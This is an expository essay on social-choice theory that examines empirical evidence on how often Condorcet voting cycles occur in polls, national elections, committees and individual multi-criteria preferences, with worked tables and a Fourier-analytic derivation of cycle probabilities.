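The Condorcet Internet Voting Service is a free website where anybody can set up a ranked poll. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 73.62% of its 22,309 usable polls. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is more options and far fewer voters than in the public elections.

Andrew Myers, who runs the service, examined the effect of group size in *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections* (2024). Electowiki, an online encyclopedia of voting methods, reports in its entry *Condorcet winner criterion* that he found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300.

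Under impartial culture, larger groups with an odd number of voters have more cycles, so the polls don't behave like random rankings. We would expect the rise towards 98.8% if voters in most polls share some preferences, since larger samples reproduce these more reliably. Fewer than a quarter of all the polls may have contained cycles, because a poll can also lack a winner when two options tie.

In a poll with two voters, an option has a majority over another only if both voters prefer it, so there can be no cycle. There is a strict Condorcet winner only if both voters have the same favourite. With four voters, a majority needs three votes, or 75%, and three options cannot form a cycle at any threshold above two thirds. The figures below are for three options under impartial culture:

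| Voters | Condorcet winner | Cycle | No winner because of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 0% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0% |

Whether the number of voters is odd or even matters far more here than the size of the group. Ties become less common as groups grow. If voters choose between two options by tossing a coin, ten voters tie 25% of the time and three hundred tie less than 5%. The share of polls with a winner would therefore rise with size even if cycles were equally common at every size.

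Neither Todd and Volić's figure nor Myers's percentages separate ties from cycles. The 26.38% of polls without a winner is therefore an upper limit on how often top cycles occur, and the true frequency could be much lower.

Other small electorates usually have a winner. Calia and colleagues found one in 66 of 69 elections in trade unions and similar organisations, and in 75 of 77 votes for baseball awards. The award for which Porcello beat Verlander had about as many voters as the average internet poll with a winner. Calia and colleagues suggest that baseball writers agree more because their ballots are public, which puts pressure on them to support a consensus choice. The writers also watched the same season and saw the same statistics, so they would probably agree to some extent even if their ballots were secret.

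### Three voters drawn from a real electorate

The low success rate of small polls is weak evidence about a committee of three, because such a committee, with strict rankings, lacks a winner only when there is a cycle. Polls with exactly three or five voters and complete ballots would be a better guide, and researchers could select them because the service's data are public.

We can also treat the ballots from a large election as a culture, as Regenwetter and colleagues did with survey answers, and calculate how often three voters drawn at random from it would produce a majority cycle. The counts by McCune for Oakland, and by Graham-Squire and McCune for five other elections, are detailed enough for this. The calculation uses the last three candidates in each election and leaves out voters who ranked only one of them.

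| Election | Cycle in the electorate? | Cycles among three random voters |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Yes | 5.3% |
| Oakland District 4, 2022 | Yes | 5.2% |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | No | 4.6% |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | No | 3.5% |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | No | 3.3% |
| Alaska special election, August 2022 | No | 1.9% |

All six figures are below the 5.6% for impartial culture, including those for Minneapolis and Oakland, where the whole electorate had a cycle and no majority winner. Most committees of three drawn from those two electorates would have had a majority winner. In the other four elections, the electorate had a majority winner, but a small share of committees would not have had one.

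Researchers studied these elections because their results were unusual, often due to close contests between three strong candidates. A committee drawn from a more ordinary election would probably have a cycle less often. But the figures are only for three options, and a committee choosing among nine options would have many more chances of a cycle. Real committees are also not usually random samples. Some consist of like-minded people, while others deliberately include representatives of opposed interests.

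### Options that never reached the ballot

Ballots can show cycles only among the options voters could rank. In most elections, parties, primaries and the cost of campaigning have already removed many possible candidates. Removing any one option from a cycle of three breaks it. If Arab had not stood in Minneapolis, Gordon would have beaten all the remaining candidates, and the ballots would have shown no cycle.

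Alaska's primary allows at most four candidates through to the ranked election. Electowiki's entry suggests that two-party domination may partly explain why so many American elections have a Condorcet winner. The public records therefore show how often cycles occur among the candidates left after this selection, which may be less often than among all the candidates voters might have considered.

Contests with many candidates and less screening of candidates often don't collect rankings. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2016), in *Trump, Condorcet and Borda*, suggests that the record number of candidates in the 2016 Republican presidential primaries may have made voting paradoxes more likely. But when voters can mark only one candidate, their ballots don't show how they would have ranked the others.

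Ballots on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable contain more information, but researchers still have to use a model to reconstruct the rankings. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructed rankings for seven elections and found a consistent majority order in six of them.

The gap is wider for policies, because whoever sets the agenda usually puts only a few proposals to a vote. Suppose a council votes for a new road over no change. A majority might have preferred a tunnel to the road, and a different majority might have preferred no change to the tunnel. If nobody proposed the tunnel, the council's records would show no sign of a cycle.

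## What surveys of voters show

Surveys can provide some of the information that ballots leave out. Researchers can ask people about every sizeable party, including ones they would never vote for, and work out each person's ranking from the answers. Respondents aren't limited to a ballot with three places, and they gain nothing by misstating their preferences.

The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems is an international project whose members ask national samples the same questions after elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, turned these ratings into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election.

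### Cycles in 253 elections

A respondent who gives B eight points, A six and C five has the ranking BAC. Barbaro and Kurella treated equal ratings as indifference and put unrated parties at the bottom of a respondent's ranking. They then compared each pair of parties (or candidates, in presidential elections), counting only respondents who preferred one to the other.

None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a top cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. Another four elections had a cycle below a Condorcet winner. In total, 5 of the 8,099 sets of three options (0.06%) were cyclic, compared with about 710 expected under impartial culture.

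A cycle in the electorate might not appear in a sample, so Barbaro and Kurella used the *bootstrap*. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents with replacement, so a new sample could include some people several times and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle.

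The Peruvian cycle was fragile, since the majorities formed a consistent order in 73.9% of the new samples. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared from every sample, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. But such weights exist for only some of the elections, and they can also make cycles more common. In Croatia in 2007, weighting raised the share of samples with a cycle from 1.2% to 11.4%.

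Barbaro and Kurella's article singles out only two parliamentary elections in which a notable share of the new samples had cycles, Peru in 2011 (18%) and Iceland in 2003 (11%). Their *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025) lists others, including Hong Kong in 2012 (8.2%), Latvia in 2018 (7.8%) and Chile in 2017 (7.0%). It also gives joint winners for Hong Kong in 2012 and Slovenia in 1996, presumably because two parties tied. If we treat the shares as probabilities and add them up, we should expect only about one real top cycle among the 253 elections.

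A sample is more likely to get the majority order wrong than to produce a cycle. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats beat the Christian Democrats in about 25% of the new samples, but every sample had a consistent order because the Christian Democrats were well ahead of the Greens. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman call this kind of error *misrepresentation* and treat it as a separate problem from cycles.

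### Why the majorities rarely form a circle

Strict single-peakedness can't explain these results. In a large survey, almost every possible ranking has at least one supporter, so conditions such as value restriction nearly always fail. A single dimension is not enough either. Barbaro and Kurella used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how many underlying dimensions account for a set of ratings. They needed three dimensions in 49% of elections and two in another 34%.

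Their explanation is a looser pattern. Among any three parties, people tend to rank the ideologically middle one last less often than either of the others. Suppose the parties are L, M and R, from left to right, and every voter has a strict ranking. In one of the two possible cycles, R beats L and L beats M. If 55% of voters support each of these results, at least 10% must support both, and those voters hold the ranking RLM, which puts M last. The opposite cycle similarly needs voters with the ranking LRM, which also puts M last.

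If only 5% of voters rank the parties RLM, the majorities for R over L and L over M can exceed 50% by a combined total of at most five percentage points. In a large electorate, a middle party that few people rank last can still be part of a cycle, but only if two contests are close at once and both go in the direction that forms the cycle.

To check that ideology shapes preferences, Barbaro and Kurella compared people's ratings of parties with the distance between their own left–right position and the party's. Ratings fell as distance grew, and distance alone accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. They emphasise a higher figure, 83%, but this includes differences between respondents and between elections that the model does not explain. They add that the effect of distance does not vary significantly between elections, although in their own estimates the slope varies a good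 deal, with a standard deviation of 1.65 around an average of -2.32.

They also tested whether respondents placed each party in every rank equally often, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429 parties and candidates. This is strong evidence against impartial culture but weak evidence against cycles, because the near-cyclic culture in which half the voters hold ABC and a quarter each hold CAB and BCA would fail the same test.

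### The Netherlands in 2017

The closest three-way contest in the data was between the centrist Democrats 66 (D66), the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks. D66 came fourth in the election, with 12% of the vote, but it was the Condorcet winner in the survey of 938 people. The figures below come from the counts in Barbaro and Kurella's supplement.

| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Indifferent | Margin |
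|---|---|---|---|---|
| D66 against VVD | 342 | 327 | 269 | 15 |
| VVD against GroenLinks | 376 | 368 | 194 | 8 |
| D66 against GroenLinks | 309 | 274 | 355 | 35 |

A cycle would arise if GroenLinks overtook D66 while the other two results stayed the same, or if GroenLinks overtook the VVD and the VVD overtook D66. The second possibility looks easy because the margins are only 8 and 15 respondents.

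Barbaro and Kurella argue that it isn't. The only ranking that helps with both changes puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and just 50 of the 938 respondents held it. Sixteen more people with that ranking would create a cycle, but sixteen people drawn at random would almost never all hold it. Most other respondents would help with one change and hinder the other, or hinder both. D66 was last for only 125 respondents, compared with 250 for GroenLinks and 268 for the VVD.

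This argument exaggerates the difficulty, because a bootstrap sample redraws all 938 respondents, which typically shifts each margin by about 25. A normal approximation based on the published counts implies that about 2% of samples should have a cycle among these three parties. The same method reproduces the 25% figure for Germany, but the 2% estimate is hard to reconcile with the 0.01% that Barbaro and Kurella report for the Netherlands.

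Even so, 2% is low for two such close contests. A sample with more VVD supporters than usual helps the VVD against both D66 and GroenLinks, so it makes one upset more likely and the other less likely.

Under impartial culture, by contrast, near-ties lead to a cycle a quarter of the time, but only if the margins are small compared with the square root of the number of voters. For an electorate of ten million, that square root is about 3,200, while D66's lead over the VVD, 1.6% of respondents, would be about 160,000 votes. Most elections that look close in percentage terms have margins far too large for that result to apply.

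D66's position in the middle also makes a cycle less likely. If all three contests had been exactly tied, with the margins correlated as they are in this survey, about 5% of large samples would have had a cycle, compared with 8.8% under impartial culture. D66's actual leads reduce the figure further, from 5% to 2%.

### Missing winners without cycles

Other researchers have used the same project's surveys and reached a seemingly opposite result. In *The Core of the Party System*, Desai and Kalandrakis (2022) tested 1,176 parties in 196 surveys. In 113 of these surveys, they could reject, for every party, the hypothesis that it was a strict Condorcet winner. In the published version (Kalandrakis and Desai, 2025), they estimate that between 13.8% and 42.3% of surveys had a strict winner.

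The disagreement is about how to count indifferent respondents. For Desai and Kalandrakis, a strict winner needs more than half of *all* respondents to prefer it to each rival, so indifferent respondents count against it. Barbaro and Kurella leave them out of the comparison. In the Dutch survey, D66 beats the VVD by 342 to 327 under Barbaro and Kurella's method, but those 342 respondents are only 36% of the sample, so D66 is not a strict winner under Desai and Kalandrakis's definition.

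So most of the missing winners are not evidence of cycles. Desai and Kalandrakis also looked for *core parties*. A party is a core party if there is no rival that a majority of all respondents prefer to it. They found at least one possible core party in every survey.

However, there can be a cycle by Barbaro and Kurella's count even when a party is in the core. Suppose that 20% of people hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other 40% are indifferent between all three options. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 40% to 20%. No option loses to a majority of the whole population, so all three are in the core. Barbaro and Kurella's direct search for cycles is therefore the more relevant evidence here.

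An earlier study, *Electoral Majorities, Political Parties, and Collective Representation* (McDonald, Budge and Best, 2012), also found a Condorcet winner in each of twelve countries, but it inferred preferences from how likely people said they were to vote for each party. As Desai and Kalandrakis point out, someone may prefer A to B but be more likely to vote for B, for instance because A has no chance of winning. The two studies find different Condorcet winners in more than half of the countries they both cover, although they used surveys from different years.

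### Reported cycles in Denmark, Romania and the United States

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that cycles are almost universal, and that we rarely notice them because we lack good information about people's rankings. According to Barbaro and Kurella, Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review found that the practical importance of cycles was still far from settled, largely because reliable data were scarce. Before their own study, Barbaro and Kurella knew of only two national elections that had probably involved a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

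Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a majority cycle in a Danish poll that compared politicians two at a time as choices for prime minister, and presented it as the first known case in a large electorate. Barbaro and Kurella's results don't contradict this. Their data do not include the 1994 election, and for parliamentary elections they compared parties, so a cycle among party leaders would not appear. For the Danish elections of 1998 and 2001, their results agree with Kurrild-Klitgaard's later work, which used different data.

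The American evidence is weaker. Potthoff and Munger (2021), in *Condorcet Loser in 2016*, used ratings of the presidential candidates Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. They concluded that Johnson may have been the Condorcet winner, but that there may have been no clear winner. Trump apparently lost to each of the other three, so any top cycle must have consisted of Clinton, Johnson and Stein. The lack of a clear winner could mean there was a cycle, or only that a contest was too close for the sample to settle. Barbaro and Kurella couldn't check the result, because their data lack ratings of more than two candidates for most American presidential elections.

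A better-supported case is Romania's 2009 presidential election, which had eleven candidates. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) describes an analysis by Warren Smith, who collected polls that matched the leading candidates against one another. In these polls, Crin Antonescu beat Traian Băsescu, Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană, and Geoană beat Antonescu. A second cycle had Sorin Oprescu in Antonescu's place. Allowing for sampling error, Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99% and the probability of no Condorcet winner above 95%.

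In Barbaro and Kurella's survey, by contrast, Geoană is the Condorcet winner, and only 6.4% of the bootstrap samples have a cycle. But Băsescu beat Geoană in the official runoff by 50.33% to 49.66%. If we accept that result and Geoană's other victories in the survey, only Băsescu could have been the Condorcet winner. There was then a cycle if Antonescu or Oprescu would have beaten Băsescu, as the polls suggest.

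Neither source is conclusive. Smith combined polls from a campaign during which opinions could change, while the survey took place after the election and its results differ from the official count. But the example shows that a consistent majority order in a survey does not prove that the voters had one, especially if a decisive contest was almost tied.

Surveys taken after a general election can miss cycles among candidates who dropped out earlier, because they do not usually ask about those candidates. Kurrild-Klitgaard suggests that Republican voters may have had such a cycle among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker in 2015, early in the contest for the presidential nomination.

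### Professional societies

Preferences among candidates for office in a professional society might depend less on left and right. Several such societies have held elections in which members mark every candidate they approve of.

*Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* covers ten three-candidate elections and mock elections held by approval voting, at bodies that included the Mathematical Association of America and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman used a model to reconstruct the members' rankings, and it was suitable for seven of the ten.

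Several sets of rankings can produce the same approval ballots, so the method gives multiple possible solutions for each election. In six of the seven elections, no solution contained a cycle. In the seventh, at least one did, so it is unclear whether the members had cyclic majorities.

This is a more demanding test than finding one plausible set of rankings without a cycle. But the conclusion still depends on the model, which did not fit the other three elections, and each election had only three candidates. The results are encouraging because they come from different organisations and a different kind of data, but seven elections are too few to establish how common cycles are.

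### What ratings can hide

Many respondents give two or more parties the same rating. In the Dutch survey, only 406 of the 938 respondents (43%) put D66, the VVD and GroenLinks in a strict order. Some of the others were probably truly indifferent, but an eleven-point scale is fairly coarse, and someone who gives two parties a six may still slightly prefer one.

These hidden preferences could create a cycle. Suppose that of the 355 people with no recorded preference between D66 and GroenLinks, 196 (about 55%) really leaned towards GroenLinks and 159 towards D66, while the other ties broke evenly. GroenLinks would then beat D66 by two votes, which would complete the cycle.

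Barbaro and Kurella tried to deal with ties by adding a random number between -1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, and repeated this 10,000 times for each election. The added numbers also reverse about 15% of the preferences that rest on a one-point difference in ratings. Cycles appeared in more than 5% of the repetitions in only four elections, which shows that small random errors seldom produce a cycle. The test can't show what would happen if the preferences hidden by ties leaned in one direction, because random numbers split the ties about evenly.

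Missing answers raise a similar problem. Barbaro and Kurella left out the 8% of people who rated no party at all, and ranked unrated parties last for everybody else. If many people have not heard of a small party, this puts it at the bottom of many rankings and makes the electorate look more uniform. As a check, they replaced each missing rating with the party's median rating, and cycles remained just as rare. But this also gives everybody who left out a party the same rating of it. Desai and Kalandrakis instead dropped the 69 of 1,245 parties that too few people had rated.

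The timing of the surveys could also make voters look more alike. Desai and Kalandrakis warn that people may overstate their liking for successful parties and understate it for marginal ones. Interviews after an election would give respondents an obvious winner to favour. None of the researchers measured the size of this effect.

Turning ratings into rankings seems to work reasonably well. Barbaro and Kurella cite a German data set in which people both rated and directly ranked the parties, and the two orders agreed closely. But someone who scores every party on the same scale can't report a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, so these surveys can't measure how often individual voters have cyclic preferences.

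The surveys in Desai and Kalandrakis also covered only six parties on average, and most voters had known these parties for years. Under impartial culture, six options would leave about 31% of large electorates without a Condorcet winner, so the near-absence of top cycles is strong evidence that preferences about national parties have a good deal of structure. We can't assume the same structure for a long list of policies that people have only just heard of. Even with it, a group of three people could have cycles more often than a large electorate.

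## Treating one person's criteria as voters

Although party ratings can't reveal cycles within one person, Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, suggested how such cycles might arise. On their account, a person looks at a choice from several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and prefers whichever option is closer to a majority of these points. Preferences are *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Feld and Grofman expected most, but not all, of such a person's preferences to be transitive, and the exceptions to follow a clear pattern.

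### Majority voting among ideal points

The earlier map of three households and three workshop sites can also describe one person looking for a flat near the office at (0, 0), a sister at (6, 0) and the sea at (3, 6). If the person always prefers whichever of two flats is closer to at least two of these places, then flats at the three sites, A (1, 2), B (4, 0) and C (4, 4), produce an intrapersonal cycle.

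Feld and Grofman worked out which options can form cycles of this kind. For any direction, such as west to east, the person's *preference line* runs at right angles to that direction through the median ideal point along it. When two options differ only in that direction, the one closer to the preference line wins, because the median point and all the ideal points on one side of the line are closer to that option.

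Each direction has a preference line. The smallest circle that touches all these lines is the person's *shell*, and its centre serves as an approximate ideal point. If all the perspectives have the same ideal point, the shell shrinks to that point and the person's preferences are transitive.

The larger the shell, the further internal majorities can depart from a ranking by distance from the centre. But if one option is further from the centre than another by more than twice the shell's radius, the person must prefer the closer one. The line halfway between the two options is then more than one radius from the centre, so the whole shell is on the closer option's side, and so is the preference line for that comparison.

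For three options to form a cycle, the shell must also cross at least two of the three halfway lines between them. Suppose it crosses only the line between B and C. Points on this line are equally far from B and C, so where the shell crosses it, A is either closer than both or further than both. Because the shell doesn't cross either of A's halfway lines, A beats both of the others or loses to both, so there is no cycle.

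The three halfway lines meet at the point equally far from all three options. If the options form an equilateral triangle, a cycle is possible only when the centre of the shell is within two radii of that point. Cycles should therefore mostly involve options about equally far from the shell's centre. Feld and Grofman compare this to tennis, where the top player may beat the fiftieth and the fiftieth may beat the hundredth, but nobody expects the hundredth to beat the top player.

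The limit is looser for other triangles. If the smallest angle between the options is *a*, the centre can be up to 1/sin(*a*/2) radii from the meeting point, which is more than eleven radii when *a* is ten degrees.

### Whether the shell is small

With three ideal points, the shell is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle they form. For the flat-hunter, its centre is at (3, 1.85) and its radius is 1.85. Flats A, B and C are almost equally far from the centre, at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 units, as the theory leads us to expect.

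But the flat-hunter is certain to prefer the flat nearer the centre only when the two flats' distances from it differ by more than 3.7 units. That is more than half the distance between any two of the places the person wants to be near, so many comparisons remain open. Feld and Grofman expect shells to be generally fairly small, because most people have something close to an ideal point at their centre. They assume this and offer no measurements to support it.

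A shell is small if the ideal points are close together or nearly on a line. If the sea were at (3, 1) instead of (3, 6), the radius would fall from 1.85 to 0.49, although the office and the sister would still be six units apart. Having the points nearly on a line is a looser version of the single dimension in Black's theorem. Many ideal points spread evenly around a centre would also give a small shell, but a person may have only a few perspectives.

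The guarantee also applies only to a single comparison. In the workshop example, three majority votes moved the site from near the middle of the triangle to well outside it. The four successive sites were 0.15, 3.75, 6.1 and 9.3 units from the centre of the shell. No single move added more than 3.7 units to this distance, but together they led from almost the best position to one that is worse from every perspective. With enough options available, a person who decided by internal majority vote could make the same series of moves.

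Some criteria don't have an ideal point within reach. A tenant who wants low rent will always prefer a cheaper flat, so the ideal point for rent is far off in the direction of lower rents. If several criteria have distant ideal points in different directions, the triangle between them is huge and so is the shell. The shell can then cover all the flats on the market, in which case Feld and Grofman's results rule nothing out.

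Feld and Grofman also proved that the same geometry applies to a group whose members each decide by majority vote among their own criteria. The group's majority preferences have their own shell, which limits cycles in the same way. The group's decisions therefore keep some structure even when individuals are inconsistent, though the group's shell may be large.

### When the outcomes of a gamble vote

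A person with only one aim, such as winning money, can still face a voting paradox. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter*, apply Condorcet's example to someone choosing between gambles. The voters are now the *states* that determine what each gamble pays. Here is an example with three gambles on one roll of a die:

| Roll | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C | Ranking |
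|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | £30 | £20 | £10 | ABC |
| 3 or 4 | £10 | £30 | £20 | BCA |
| 5 or 6 | £20 | £10 | £30 | CAB |

Suppose a person compares gambles two at a time and takes the one more likely to give the better result. A pays more than B on four of the six rolls, B pays more than C on four, and C pays more than A on four. The person therefore takes A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle in which each choice has a two-thirds chance of giving the better result.

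The gambles can also depend on separate rolls. For example, one die could have the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a second 1, 6 and 8, and a third 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The 27 equally likely combinations of numbers act as 27 voters, who split 15 to 12 on each pair. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) calls this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox and uses lotteries built on it to test whether people's choices follow the cycle.

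Butler and Blavatskyy discuss philosophical and economic arguments against cyclic choice and conclude that such choices can be justified. Their case seems strongest for contests. If two players each choose a die and the higher roll wins a prize, the best choice can depend on which die the other player has, which gives an advantage to whoever chooses second.

It is weaker for somebody who keeps the money. Gambles A, B and C each pay £10, £20 or £30 with equal probability, so anyone offered just one of them would have no reason to care which. Yet a person who follows the rule would, like the tenant with cyclic preferences, pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began. The rule also ignores how much better a result is. If C's top prize rose from £30 to £300, its average payout would rise from £20 to £110, but the rule would still rank B above C because B would pay more on four rolls out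 of six.

The world determines a gamble's states, so how often the states' rankings form a cycle depends on which gambles are on offer. The example shows that one person with one aim can have cyclic preferences, but it isn't evidence of how well that person's criteria agree.

### How criteria differ from voters

A person usually has only a few criteria, so the earlier results for large electorates, in which chance differences average out, don't apply. The figures for committees of three or five are a better guide. Criteria can also differ in importance and show how much better one option is than another, whereas most ballots count equally and only rank the options.

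A person can treat criteria much like voters. *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) analyses a family of methods for comparing two options in three steps. The person decides which option, if either, each attribute favours, compares the importance of the attributes favouring each option, and chooses the option whose attributes are together more important. Simple and weighted majority voting both belong to this family. Several psychologists have proposed such methods as simple ways for people to compare complicated options. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, the main peculiarity of these methods is that they treat differences crudely, since an attribute counts the same whether it favours an option slightly or strongly.

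The family also includes *lexicographic* preferences, in which the most important attribute decides and the others only break ties. These are transitive if every attribute ranks the options consistently, including its ties. But they can be cyclic if the person ignores small differences. Suppose that a tenant takes the cheaper of two flats when the rents differ by at least £50, and otherwise takes the larger one:

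| Flat | Monthly rent | Floor space |
|---|---|---|
| D | £900 | 50 square metres |
| E | £940 | 55 square metres |
| F | £980 | 60 square metres |

The tenant prefers E to D and F to E, because in each pair the rents differ by only £40 and the tenant chooses the one with more space. But D is £80 cheaper than F, so the tenant prefers D to F, which completes a cycle. Two criteria could not form a cycle by majority vote, but they can here because the tenant treats the rents of D and E as equal, and those of E and F as equal, but not those of D and F.

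A threshold can also prevent cycles if the person applies it to the overall result. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a weighted majority rule under which one option beats another only if the weight in its favour exceeds the weight against it by a set amount. If every criterion has a strict ranking, an option with a lead of more than a third of the total weight has more than two thirds of the weight in its favour. Requiring such a lead rules out cycles among three options, as requiring more than two thirds of the votes does in a committee, but it leaves many comparisons undecided.

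### Adding up strengths

Instead of counting criteria, a person can score every option on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results. If T(A) is the total for A, the person prefers A to B when T(A) is greater than T(B). A cycle would then require

T(A) > T(B) > T(C) > T(A),

which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The same argument works for any number of criteria and options, however much the criteria disagree.

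The three flats in the first rent example formed a majority cycle. Suppose that the flat-hunter values each minute saved on the journey to work at £10 a month and each square metre of floor space at £7 a month:

| Flat | Rent | Cost of journey | Value of space | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | £400 | £420 | £880 |
| B | £1,000 | £150 | £315 | £835 |
| C | £1,100 | £250 | £490 | £860 |

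B has the lowest net cost, followed by C and then A. A beat B in a majority vote because A was cheaper and larger, but those two advantages are worth only £205 a month, while B's shorter journey is worth £250. Each criterion still ranks the flats as before, and only the way of combining the criteria has changed.

An option's score on a criterion has to be fixed, whatever the person is comparing the option with. Majority voting is also a kind of addition, but it breaks this condition by counting every difference as +1 or -1, however large.

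Exaggerating large differences can also cause cycles. In the die example, gamble A pays £10 more than B in two of the three states and £20 less in the other. The plain differences add up to zero, so A and B are level, as are the other two pairs. Under majority voting, only the number of states each gamble wins counts, so A is ahead. If the person squares each difference before adding it, A gains 100 twice and loses 400, so B is ahead. The same calculation puts C ahead of B and A ahead of C, forming a cycle in the opposite direction from the majority cycle.

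Adding up strengths also requires a common scale. The flat-hunter needs a rate for exchanging minutes for pounds, and counting the criteria on which each flat is better may be easier than working out that rate. A person might add up strengths when the quantities are familiar and count criteria when they are not.

Sotala's bidding subagents fall between these cases. If the mind adds up the bids for each action, the actions have a consistent order at any moment. The order can still change when the bids do, as when the diner stops wanting dinner and wants to escape, but a change of preference over time is not a cycle. Cycles become possible if the bid for an action depends on which alternative it is compared with.

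### Unequal weights

If a person does decide by a weighted majority of criteria, the weights matter only because they determine which combinations of criteria can win. When three criteria have 45%, 30% and 25% of the weight, any two outweigh the third, so the results are always the same as with equal weights. The probability of a cycle among three options under impartial culture is therefore still 5.6%. If one criterion has more than half the weight, it decides every comparison and a cycle is impossible.

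For larger numbers of criteria, Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula that applies to any weights. It assumes three options and impartial culture. The probability of a cycle is

1/4 + (3/4) × S, where S = W₀ - W₁/3 + W₂/9 - W₃/27 + ...

Each W is a *Fourier weight*, a property of the voting rule, not the weight of a criterion. The Fourier weight at level k is multiplied by (-1/3)ᵏ.

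O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof. Ask each criterion three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? Record each yes as +1 and each no as -1. The voting rule turns the criteria's answers to each question into one overall answer, which is also +1 or -1. Call the three overall answers u, v and w. There is a cycle exactly when they are all the same. The expression

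(1 + uv + vw + wu) / 4

equals 1 when all three answers are the same and 0 when one differs, so its average is the probability of a cycle. Under impartial culture, the products uv, vw and wu all have the same average, and this average is S.

The 1/4 in the formula is the probability of a cycle when the three overall answers are independent coin tosses. S is negative when the overall answers to two questions tend to differ, which brings the probability of a cycle below 1/4.

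To calculate S, we write the voting rule as a sum of products of the criteria's answers. For three equal criteria with answers x, y and z, the majority answer is

½x + ½y + ½z - ½xyz.

For example, if x and y are +1 and z is -1, the formula gives ½ + ½ - ½ + ½ = 1, so the majority answer is yes. The Fourier weight at level k is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that multiply k answers together. Here the three coefficients of ½ give a weight of 3/4 at level 1, and the single coefficient of -½ gives 1/4 at level 3. (O'Donnell's notes print one half for both, which appears to be a slip.) The weights add up to 1 for any rule that always answers +1 or -1. A large weight at level 1 means that the result mostly follows the criteria taken one at a time, while weight at higher levels reflects the effects of particular combinations of criteria.

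The factor (-1/3)ᵏ comes from the consistency of each criterion's ranking. As found earlier, preferences for A over B and for A over C have a correlation of 1/3. A cycle involves C over A instead of A over C, so the correlation becomes -1/3. Because the criteria are independent, their correlations multiply when a term multiplies the answers of k criteria. For three equal criteria, S is therefore 3/4 × (-1/3) + 1/4 × (-1/27), or -7/27. The probability of a cycle is 1/4 - 7/36, which is the familiar 1/18.

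With five equal criteria, each one decides the result when the other four split two against two, which has a probability of 6/16, or 3/8. For weighted majority rules, this probability is also the criterion's coefficient at level 1. Squaring it gives 9/64, and the five criteria together give 45/64. The remaining weight is 10/64 at level 3 and 9/64 at level 5, so

S = -(45/3 + 10/27 + 9/243) / 64 = -0.2407,

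and the probability of a cycle is 0.25 - 0.75 × 0.2407, or 6.9%. This matches the earlier count of 5/72.

Now suppose that one criterion has a weight of 3 and the other four have a weight of 1 each. The heavy criterion wins unless all four light ones oppose it. It is decisive with probability 7/8, which contributes 49/64 at level 1. Each light criterion is decisive only when the other three light ones all oppose the heavy one, which has a probability of 1/8, so the four of them contribute 4/64. This gives 53/64 at level 1, with 10/64 at level 3 and 1/64 at level 5, so

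S = -(53/3 + 10/27 + 1/243) / 64 = -0.2819,

and the probability of a cycle is 0.25 - 0.75 × 0.2819, or 3.9%.

If the heavy criterion has a weight of 5, it determines every pairwise comparison. The rule is then a single term, so all the Fourier weight is at level 1, S is -1/3, and the probability of a cycle is 1/4 - 1/4 = 0.

| Weights of the criteria | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | S | Chance of a cycle |
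|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 45/64 | 10/64 | 9/64 | -0.2407 | 6.9% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 44/64 | 16/64 | 4/64 | -0.2387 | 7.1% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 53/64 | 10/64 | 1/64 | -0.2819 | 3.9% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 64/64 | 0 | 0 | -0.3333 | 0% |

Unequal weights don't always make cycles less common. With weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a cycle is slightly more likely than with equal weights. The two heavy criteria cancel out whenever they disagree, and a majority of the three light ones then decides the comparison. A single heavy criterion reduces cycles more effectively, because a cycle requires all the light criteria to disagree with it on one of the three comparisons.

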